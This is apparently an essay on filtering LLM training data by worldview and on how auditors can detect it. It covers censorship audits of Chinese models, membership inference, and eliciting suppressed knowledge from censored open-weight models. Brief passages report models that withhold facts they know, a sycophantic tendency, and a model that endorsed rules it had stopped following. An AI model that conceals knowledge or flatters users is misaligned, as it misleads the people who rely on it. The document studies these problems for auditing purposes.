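In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact from scattered hints. In one task, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction between well-known cities and a place labelled, for example, "City 50337", which was really Paris. A single distance fits a circle of places, so no one statement identifies the city, but several together do. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances so that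 the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

Researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about five cities identified only by labels, then asked which city each label stood for. The models named the right one 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred, giving 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They answered without reasoning in writing and without the statements in the prompt. When the researchers instead put up to 200 statements in the prompt, without training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at this task.

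The models did less well on other tasks. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions, they could usually define a simple function such as *x* + 14, but they struggled with more complex ones. They beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when they had to combine two functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and both models are now old, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

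The city task was also easier than recovering a filtered subject, for two reasons. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining and only had to attach a new label to it. The fine-tuning data was almost all clues, whereas in a pretraining corpus they are scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

Later papers cover a wider range of such inferences. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) distinguishes finding a pattern in many observations, as in the city task, from using facts learned earlier to explain new observations. A model trained on a filtered corpus might need to do both.

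Models trained only on old text come closer to the real problem because they lack the later theory. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, which Einstein later explained by treating light as particles. The model mostly failed and imitated the wording of old physics, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. 张 also reports an experiment in which a model shown simulated planetary systems produced a different wrong law of gravity for each.

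Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that such failures are structural, because language models have no mechanism for getting from a few observations to a new explanatory hypothesis. That looks too strong, since 张 also reports that AI overturned an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 and introduced small new abstractions in doing so. The failure of a small model trained on Victorian books is also weak evidence of what a frontier model would infer from a modern corpus with one theory missing.

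Apparent successes also need checking, because the model may have read the answer. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that their model knows about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany despite its 1930 cut-off. They attribute this to imperfect filtering. *A Language Model from 1913* traces its model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running serial that passed the date filter because the catalogue dated it to the year it began.

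### A corpus without evolution

Suppose a creationist builder wants a model that has never learned that species share ancestors. The builder could choose a filter of any width:

| What the filter removes | What remains | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages about Darwin and the public controversy | Evolutionary explanations throughout biology | The model learns the theory anyway |
| Every passage that states or assumes common ancestry | Genome comparisons, fossil sequences, records of drug resistance | The model knows the evidence but has no stated explanation for it |
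| The evidence as well | Anatomy, physiology, most chemistry | The model is ignorant of much of genetics, geology and medicine |

A hospital leaflet that explains how antibiotic resistance spreads describes natural selection, whether or not it uses the term. If ten bacteria in a billion are resistant and a drug kills all but one in ten million of the others, about 100 ordinary bacteria survive alongside the ten. The resistant share rises from one in 100 million to one in eleven. If the survivors multiply back to a billion in the same proportions, a second dose leaves almost nothing but resistant bacteria.

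Many creationists accept selection within a species and object only to common ancestry, so the builder might keep the leaflet. But the remaining text would also contain evidence of common ancestry. For example, most mammals make their own vitamin C, while humans, apes and monkeys all carry a broken copy of the gene for it. The model would have learned about family trees, and it would have learned from text about manuscripts that copies sharing the same mistake usually descend from a common original. Inferring common ancestry would mean applying a familiar idea to a new subject, which is closer to recognising Paris than to inventing general relativity.

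The corpus would also contain an alternative explanation, since the builder would presumably keep creationist pages that attribute shared features to a common designer. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of that explanation will probably repeat it before deriving one that is absent from its training data. This is a guess that a builder couldn't rely on, but an experiment could settle the question by training matched models on the middle option, with and without the creationist pages, and asking both about the broken gene.

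The widest filter would prevent the inference, but it would also remove useful knowledge from other fields. Drug researchers compare human genes with those of mice, and oil geologists date rock layers by their microscopic fossils. A model that knew neither practice would be a poor assistant even to people who never ask it about human origins.

### Ignorance, guessing and the single view

When a question depends on text that was filtered out, a model can answer "I don't know", guess confidently, or repeat the only view left in its training data. The first answer is the safest for the user, but pretraining alone seems least likely to produce it.

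*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 318 million parameters trained entirely on Classical Chinese. Its perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to the model, averaged 31.3 on 92 real historical events and 74.7 on 92 invented ones. It reached 132.8 on a third set, which gave real people fictional deeds.

So the model's probabilities distinguished fact from invention, but its answers did not. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues explain that ministers in classical texts often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and that the model learned to do the same. They treat the difference as only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run.

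Familiar wording may also partly explain the perplexity result. One phrase from a real event, about a general marching out of Longxi, appeared 40 times in the corpus, while the corresponding phrase from an invented campaign never appeared. Even so, higher perplexity did not lead any of the study's eight small models, in three languages, to express doubt. A developer who wants a filtered model to admit ignorance will probably have to train it to do so in post-training, much as Rathi and Radford trained theirs to refuse health questions.

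Without such training, a model tends to guess. Rathi and Radford's masked model attributed botulism to bullying. When the writer Robin Sloan asked Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, the principle behind digital computers, it answered "I think not" and added that electricity could not illustrate logic at all. This was a single exchange, and Sloan concedes that it was not a fair test.

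Larger tests of the history models show gaps in their knowledge, but not how they respond when asked about those gaps. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that Talkie's chat version correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the events before its cut-off and none of those after. The benchmark counted only correct answers, so the other responses could be refusals or inventions.

A filtered model can also fail by repeating a single view. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Those answers are reasonable given its training text. A worldview-driven filter can similarly make a model repeat one side of a current dispute, because next-word training pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in its corpus.

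Suppose that 70% of the statements on some question are right and 30% are wrong, and a filter removes 95% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. For every 100 original statements, 3.5 right ones and 30 wrong ones remain, so about 90% of the remaining statements are wrong. A model that matched those proportions would be badly calibrated to the world even though it was well calibrated to its corpus.

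Asking a model the same question many times can help tell the two failures apart. If asked the age of the oldest human fossils, a model that is guessing may give 5,000 years, then 40,000, then two million, while a model that has absorbed one view will give 6,000 every time. The second model is more misleading because users often take consistency as a sign of reliability.

### Calibration in models trained on curated text

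Direct measurements are scarce. The best available study, *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, February 2026), concerns an educational filter that was not motivated by a worldview. The researchers trained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. Some mixtures used the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu, and others the less selective RefinedWeb.

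The table shows how results changed when FineWeb-Edu replaced RefinedWeb. "Inference" means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "Alignment" is the correlation between a model's accuracy and its average confidence across tests. A higher number means the model is more confident on the tests where it is more accurate.

| Model size | Inference accuracy | Inference alignment | Science accuracy |
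|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million | +5.0 points | −0.80 | +2.1 points |
| 1 billion | −4.4 points | +0.16 | +2.5 points |

In the small model, inference accuracy rose while alignment fell from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger model, inference accuracy fell and alignment rose. Science accuracy improved at both sizes, with a slight loss of alignment. A builder who checked only the small model's inference accuracy would have approved the filter despite the drop in alignment, and one who tested only the small model would have been wrong about the larger one.

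The size of the collapse may be unreliable, because the inference category contains only four tests and a correlation over so few can vary widely. Alignment also differs from ordinary calibration, since it measures whether confidence rises with accuracy across tests, not whether the two match. A model that was 70%, 80% and 90% confident on three tests but right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time would have perfect alignment, despite being overconfident by 30 points each time.

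Later training can change the pattern as well. Fan and colleagues compared models' confidence before and after instruction training and found a correlation of roughly 0.7 in the small models but only 0.4 in the larger ones. Confidence learned in pretraining may therefore only weakly predict the finished model's confidence.

Commercial models trained on carefully selected text provide weaker evidence. OpenAI's 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short, deliberately difficult factual questions. The larger model answered about 17% correctly and 78% incorrectly, and declined to answer only about 5%. The smaller model answered 7% correctly and 91% incorrectly. OpenAI attributes the weak recall to the models' small size, and the gap between the two supports that explanation. Selective training data could also have contributed, but there is no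 matched model with which to measure its effect.

Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained largely on synthetic text, got only 3% right on the same test. But Microsoft had trained it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, and it declined most of those on the test. Two models that answer equally few questions correctly can therefore differ greatly in how often they give people false answers.

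### How an average hides a local failure

A worldview-driven filter does most of its damage in a few subjects, but most tests average over many. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test questions concern an excluded subject, and the model answers them with 90% confidence and 40% accuracy. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 50 percentage points on that subject. If the model is perfectly calibrated on the other 950 questions, weighting each topic's gap by its share of the questions gives an average of 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 points, which is unlikely to cause concern.

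The usual method can hide even that. Evaluators normally group answers by confidence, without regard to topic, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the model also gives 90% confidence to 450 answers on other subjects, where it is slightly too modest:

| Answers given at 90% confidence | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded subject | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Other subjects | 450 | 430 | 95.6% |
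| All together | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The group as a whole looks perfectly calibrated. The model's modesty about everything else has cancelled its overconfidence about the excluded subject.

The mix of subjects users ask about differs from the mix in a benchmark. If half of a biology student's questions fall within the excluded subject, the average calibration gap for that student is about 25 points. To find the failure, an evaluator has to know which subjects are sensitive and report calibration separately for each.

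### Shulman's "contorted epistemology"

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI built to protect a dogma would need a "contorted epistemology" to explain why it reasons differently about sensitive subjects than about whether a piece of code will run. He said that few people would knowingly buy a service that lies to them, but that someone certain of a religious or political view might notice that honest AIs undermine it and ask for one that helps them keep believing it.

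Shulman was not discussing pretraining filters, but the same problem can arise in a filtered model. A model that has never read about common ancestry doesn't need a special way of reasoning to deny it, unless a user supplies the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use missing information once it was in the prompt, and models can sometimes go a little beyond what they are given. Talkie, which had read almost nothing about digital computers, wrote some one-line Python programs after seeing examples. In one case it reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model that could reason similarly from genome data might infer common ancestry while talking to the user. To prevent that, the builder would have to train it to reject an inference it would accept on any other subject, which is the distorted reasoning Shulman described.

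The builder might be able to make a model that uses a theory without believing it, as people can. An unsigned preface to Copernicus's 1543 book, for example, described the moving Earth as a device for calculation that need not be true. A creationist model could likewise use evolutionary trees to choose an animal for a drug trial and deny, when asked, that the animal is related to humans.

Experiments on models have given mixed results. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a case in which training a model to use 19th-century bird names made it behave as if it lived in the 19th century. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a manner trained in one subject often appears in others at a predictable rate. Restricting training to the later layers of the network reduced the spread of a tendency to give unsafe answers.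 Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a concern for a product meant to reassure believers. The same restriction did little to limit it, and it appeared in new subjects about as often as in the original one.

Yet models can also apply a belief in some contexts but not in others. The shipping model that Baines and colleagues trained kept endorsing its charter of fair rules after it had stopped following them. A builder may therefore be able to keep the dogma separate from the model's other answers, though perhaps without much control over where the boundary falls. Someone with no interest in the dogma would be most likely to get a bad answer on questions near that boundary, such as why a flu vaccine needs updating.

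Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding and that views will largely converge on the truth where there is one. He worries more about governments. A regime that chose officials using an AI designed to maximise loyalty could end up with leaders who believe the regime's propaganda and act on it.

Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks if the library contains it. It works less well when the model is confident in a guess, because many systems let the model control when to search, and a model that is 90% sure is unlikely to do so. The builder can fix this by making the system search every time.

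Neither arrangement helps if the same builder has filtered the library. Even an open library may not change a single view the model has absorbed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that had been reliable earlier in training than from unreliable ones. Those experiments tested training text, but if retrieved text works similarly, a model trained on claims that biology journals are corrupt might find the right article and discount it.

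## How filtering can be detected

An outsider who suspects that a developer filtered a model's training text has to show that the model lacks something and that filtering is the reason. The gap is often easy to show, but whether the outsider can trace it to filtering depends mostly on their access, which ranges from a chat window to the developer's training records.

### Questions to a public chatbot

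The cheapest test compares a chatbot's answers with those of similar models. Suppose an auditor writes 100 factual questions about a banned religious movement. Matched models answer 80% of them correctly and the suspect answers 60%. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.063

The gap of 0.20 is about 3.2 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 600 tries. With a smaller gap, the auditor would need far more questions to get equally strong evidence. If the suspect scored 75%, it would take about 1,400.

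This calculation only rules out chance. In practice an auditor rarely has a truly matched model, and the gap could have several innocent causes:

| Innocent cause | Why it lowers the score | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Language mix | The model read little text in the languages that cover the subject | Ask about other subjects covered mainly in those languages |
| Model size | Smaller models remember fewer rare facts | Ask about equally obscure facts elsewhere |
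| Training date | The events happened after the model's data ends | Use only older events |
| Post-training | The model refuses or hedges | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |

Control questions help with most of these problems. Suppose the auditor adds 100 questions about an equally obscure movement that nobody would censor, and the suspect model scores 75% while the other models score 80%. General weakness then accounts for about 5 points of the original 20-point gap. The remaining 15 points are only 1.7 standard errors from zero, because the estimate now combines four noisy scores. The auditor would need about 330 questions of each kind to get back to 3.2 standard errors.

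The number of models also limits how strong the evidence can be. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four Chinese and four American models on 58 matched pairs of political and non-political harmful requests. To test whether a model's origin explains its political refusals, the study shuffles the "Chinese" and "American" labels and checks how often a random assignment gives as large a difference. There are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect split between the two groups could occur by chance one time in 70, no matter how many requests the study uses.

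### Audits of Chinese models and Chinese-language answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

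The results on accuracy are less clear. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. But the automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so smaller differences between models mean little. The keyword method for spotting refusals agreed with other evaluations more than 90% of the time.

Pan and Xu also tested explanations other than deliberate restriction. If Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between the two groups was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which a general weakness in the Chinese models would not explain. Pan and Xu think deliberate restriction is the likely cause, but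 caution that their study can't establish it.

The answers also cannot show where the restriction lies. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. A model might guess like this because it had never read about Liu or because it had learned to avoid him. Some censorship happens outside the model. Ernie Bot's service, for example, sometimes closed a conversation and erased it.

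The study's most direct evidence of exclusion is a government announcement. After a campaign in 2025, China's internet regulator reported that BaiChuan had "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for crawling the web. The regulator didn't identify the sources, and the BaiChuan model in the study dates from 2023, so the announcement doesn't explain that model's refusals.

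Counting refusals may also become less useful. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusals to reframed answers in Chinese models that read images. A reframed answer sounds cooperative, so a search for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss it.

Censored text can also affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked seven Western models the same questions in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only the script changed, so differences in meaning or grammar could not explain a gap between the answers. When asked about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT described camps and genocide in its Traditional answer, while its Simplified answer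 focused on farming, festivals and dance and mentioned "some tense relations".

The subjects included 582 censored keywords and 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. To score the answers, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. When tested on news, it correctly labeled 93% of articles from Chinese state media and 87% from the *New York Times*. Because it mislabeled 13% of *New York Times* articles as censored, its label for a single answer is unreliable, but it can be used to compare two large sets of answers.

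Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. No model was positive on all eight tests. On refusals, they counted a significant difference in either direction as evidence, and the models together refused more often in Traditional Chinese (9,835 times) than in Simplified Chinese (7,850 times). Without the refusal tests, every model was still positive on at least two of the other six, which is more than chance would usually produce.

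The gap probably comes from the web itself. The researchers checked 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, and Common Crawl contained pages from 325 of them. An auditor who found the same gap in a new model and blamed its developer for filtering could easily be wrong.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of answers about political figures, found that some apparent refusals were claims not to know the person. Such answers are also ambiguous, because the politician might be obscure, a filter might have removed the relevant pages, or post-training might have made the model cautious.

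### What a tokenizer reveals

Companies that keep a model closed often publish its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of these merges therefore shows which sequences were most common in the tokenizer's training text.

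In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from that order. They counted the same pairs in samples of each language or kind of text, then solved for the mixture that would best reproduce the published merges. In tests on known mixtures of five sources, such as books, code and web pages, the typical error was a little over one percentage point. It was far smaller for mixtures of languages. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code.

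This method can help an auditor check whether language mix explains a gap in knowledge, but it is much less useful for finding a political filter. Ceron and colleagues labeled only 2.17% of Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus right-leaning, so removing every such document would change the mixture by little more than the method's error. The two sides of a dispute also use mostly the same words, which makes them harder to separate than books and code. A developer may also train the tokenizer on different text from the model, or reuse an old tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, come from GPT-3.5's.

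### Token probabilities and membership inference

Some services report the probability a model gives to each token, and anyone with the weights can calculate it. Membership inference uses these probabilities to estimate whether a model trained on a particular text. The simplest version averages the log-probabilities of the text's tokens and treats a high score as a sign that the model trained on it. But a formulaic press release can score high even if the model never trained on it, because its wording is easy to predict. Stronger versions correct for this by subtracting the score that a reference model gives the same text. Ideally, the reference model is identical except that it never trained on the text.

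Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the simple methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. The paper gives two main reasons: models are trained on each document very few times within a huge corpus, and texts inside and outside the corpus overlap heavily.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to see whether a stronger method would do better. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training document above a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the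 largest model, which had about a billion parameters.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and inserted new documents. Each document had a partner of similar length, source and difficulty, and they chose which of the two to insert by coin flip. The original Olmo 2 model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference. The table covers documents that the model saw once. "Pairs needed" is the number of matched pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting training on a whole collection.

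| Reference available to the tester | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52–0.57 | – |
| Published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Original model without the insertions | 0.77 | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents when the threshold allowed 1% false positives. Detection improved with repetition, and after eight exposures the test caught 79% of documents in a small sample of scientific papers.

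These error rates make it even harder to prove that a text was absent from the training data. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on a dissident's essay, and the test comes back negative. A negative result is almost as likely if the model was trained on the essay (96.2%) as if it wasn't (99%), so the probability falls only from 50% to 49.3%. A negative test on a well-matched collection, with an 80% chance of detection and 5% false positives, would lower it from 50% to about 17%. But the auditor would need similar essays that the model definitely wasn't trained on, and a close reference model, which hardly anyone outside the developer has.

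Related text also makes the test less reliable. In the Olmo 2 experiment, the model got better at predicting the scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues held back, because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was almost twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a paper itself. A model could therefore be good at predicting a banned essay after training only on its critics' writing.

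*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To convince a court, a writer has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that hadn't trained on the text. Measuring how often it does would require many models trained without the text, and nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model for this purpose. The paper suggests sounder alternatives, such as publishing text that contains randomly chosen strings and later checking whether the model assigns them a higher probability than other strings that could equally have been chosen. A higher probability can show that a developer used the page. Without one, the developer may still have used it, because the model may not have memorised the string.

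A model's probabilities are more informative about a whole subject. If a filter removed almost everything about the banned movement, the suspect model should predict new text about it worse than comparable models do, after allowing for any general weakness. Rathi and Radford measured the loss of medical knowledge this way, but they had matched models. An outsider without them would have to allow for the same innocent causes as in the question test.

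### Open weights: excluded or suppressed?

An auditor with access to a model's weights can retrain the model or inspect its internal activity to find out whether it contains information that it doesn't give when asked. Chinese open models are a good test case because their answers about some subjects are plainly censored.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include, then tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model correctly stated 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it a little further on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, it stated 73%.

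The extra training contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Other methods that added no information about the censored subjects also worked, including on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5. When asked to assess their own answers as if another model had written them, the Qwen3 models identified false ones almost as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did. A model that had never learned the facts would do poorly at this.

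So much of what these models withhold is suppressed knowledge, and their developers can't have removed every source of it from pretraining, though they may have removed some. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, which favours facts the models have learned. The missing 27% could be facts excluded from pretraining, facts too obscure for a small model to retain, or suppressed facts that the method failed to bring out.

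DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which it writes before its final answer, gives another clue. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found sensitive material in the reasoning that was missing from the answer, particularly for prompts about the Chinese government or calls to mobilise. This material was therefore removed after the model had produced it.

R1 1776 is better known but weaker evidence. The American search company Perplexity made the model in 2025 by post-training DeepSeek-R1 to answer censored questions. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained the model on factual answers from undisclosed sources. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning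 were as good as before.

The training could therefore have taught R1 1776 the facts. Its success shows that a developer can replace censored answers cheaply, but it doesn't show whether the original model already knew the facts. A better test would use facts that did not appear in Perplexity's training answers.

To show that knowledge was excluded, an auditor would ideally start with the base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse. Exclusion would be the best explanation if the model could not answer questions about the banned movement, could answer equally obscure questions about similar movements, and produced nothing more under any known method. These results would still not prove exclusion, because a better method might later draw out the missing knowledge. A single correct and detailed answer, however, would be enough to show that the model has some knowledge of the subject.

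### The corpus before and after filtering

Auditors with access to the corpus can look for the missing text directly. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of Olmo 2's training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents. They dropped the 156 candidates that overlapped. They acknowledge that such a search can miss shorter matches and heavy paraphrases.

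Searching for a viewpoint is harder, because someone has to read the pages. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds none defending a certain view, that view could still make up as much as 0.1% of the corpus, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the web portion of Olmo 3's training mix, 0.1% would be about 3 million documents.

The finished corpus also doesn't show why something is missing or over-represented. Waight and colleagues found millions of documents matching Chinese state media in a public corpus, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that this doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. Likewise, a corpus may contain few pages defending a religious minority because a filter removed them or because few people defend that minority online.

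Access to the unfiltered pool of documents removes much of this uncertainty. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed because they had the text from before and after filtering. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 pages on each side of a dispute from the pool, matched for length, style and accuracy, and finds that the filter removed 40% of one side and 20% of the other. That gap is 10 standard errors, too large to attribute plausibly to chance. If the matching was good, the filter treats the two sides differently, even if its builder didn't intend it to. But few developers release their unfiltered pool, and most release no corpus at all.

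### Verifying the training records

Publishing a corpus doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check. The developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, its order, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then runs three kinds of check:

- **Retraining.** The verifier repeats a few short stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.
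- **Memorisation.** A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If many documents show no such jump, the developer probably skipped them.
- **Data order.** The developer has to calculate the random order of training from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one document changes the entire order, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same model.

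In tests on a small GPT-2 model, the memorisation check distinguished honest training from runs that skipped as little as 5% of the documents in a stretch of training. It needed only 1% of the data, and the new checks would add about 1.3% to the cost of training. Retraining could detect undeclared extra documents, which the memorisation check can't find because the verifier doesn't have them.

Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristic and acknowledge that these methods miss small changes. They might catch a developer who claimed to have trained on a complete corpus but had skipped all of its biology, but probably not one who had skipped a few thousand pages about a massacre. A developer who openly declared an already filtered corpus would pass, because the scheme verifies only what went into training. To cover that case, the developer would also have to record a fingerprint of the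 data pool before filtering it.

Choi and colleagues' scheme requires the developer to reveal confidential data. The later *ZKPROV* (2025) avoids this by using a cryptographic proof to link a model's answer to a claimed dataset while keeping both the data and the weights private. The proof takes less than a second to generate, partly because it doesn't verify every step of training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-resistant record of training that would let others check whether a developer had used a particular sample. The scheme can protect against the exclusion of data only if the verifier has both the model and its training data. None of these schemes works if the developer refuses to take part.

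### What disclosure laws require

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers must give the approximate amount of each type of data, the names of large public datasets, and the names and running dates of their web crawlers. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Small companies can give a shorter list. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

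Providers must also use the template to describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. They don't have to list the pages they removed or describe lawful material they left out because of its viewpoint. The domain list could still provide a clue, since people would notice if a general-purpose model's summary included many encyclopedias but not Wikipedia. But a small dissident site would probably not be listed even if the provider had used every page.

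California's AB 2013, which xAI sued to block, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to state whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and for what purpose. A truthful developer would have to mention a worldview-driven filter in some form, but the required summary can be so general that "to improve quality and safety" might be enough.

### Blunt removal and thinning

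An outsider can usually notice the blunt removal of well-known facts. If every comparable model can describe the 1989 protests in Beijing and one can't, ten questions are enough to rule out chance, and the model's size, training languages and cutoff date are unlikely to explain a gap about such a famous event. Confident wrong answers on that subject alone would add to the suspicion. If the weights are open, the outsider could then test whether the knowledge was suppressed. The removal of obscure facts is harder to detect because models normally lack many of them.

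Thinning out one side of a dispute is much harder to detect. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of documents for and against a policy, and the builder removes 60% of those against. The ratio becomes 2.5 to 1. Ceron and colleagues measured at least one ordinary corpus that leans left by slightly more than that, so the thinned corpus would look no more lopsided than one nobody had deliberately tilted. A model trained on it could still give the arguments on both sides and would pass a test of facts. Its advice might favour one side, but post-training can cause that too.

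The builder could also blame the imbalance on a quality classifier, and this could be true. Without the unfiltered pool, the filter's code or an admission from someone who worked on it, an outsider would have little chance of disproving it. Most known worldview-driven filters came to light because a government published its rules or a builder, such as Sanders, described the plan in public.

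## Who decides what to exclude, and by what right

A carefully built filter is hard for outsiders to find, so users mostly have to trust whoever controls it. How much trust is reasonable depends partly on what people can do when they disagree. They might be able to object to someone who can change the filter, or switch to another model.

| Decider | Example | Who can object | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
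| Company owner | Musk or Adams | Customers and staff, with no right to an answer | Most customers, though less easily if they have built products on the model |
| State | China's regulators | Companies that help write the standards; citizens at some risk | Hardly anyone inside the country |
| Religious authority | A bishops' conference that endorses a model | Clergy, theologians and members | Adults, sometimes at a cost to family ties |
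| Public buyer | US federal agencies | Vendors, campaign groups and voters | Vendors, but not the agencies' staff or the people they serve |
| Research community | The Allen Institute for AI | Anyone who can read the published code and data | Anyone, including rivals who retrain with a different filter |
| AI classifier | The model that scores books for BrightLearn | Nobody directly | Only people who can leave whoever runs it |

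A Catholic who thinks Longbeard has misread Church teaching can complain to a bishop, and Longbeard needs the bishops' goodwill. Grok users have nobody comparable to turn to if they think Musk has misread history.

A person chooses to run the classifier, but the classifier makes the individual decisions, and it can depart from the written rule in ways nobody approved. Adams wrote BrightLearn's value system, but he presumably hasn't read most of the books that the model rejects. People whose pages are rejected usually never find out, so most of a classifier's mistakes go unchallenged.

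### The case for a free hand

A Catholic press doesn't have to print atheist pamphlets, and few people think it should. Like a press, a model builder compiles other people's writing for a purpose. Making builders include text they consider false would require giving someone the power to inspect every corpus and order corrections, and that person would probably be more dangerous than most of the builders.

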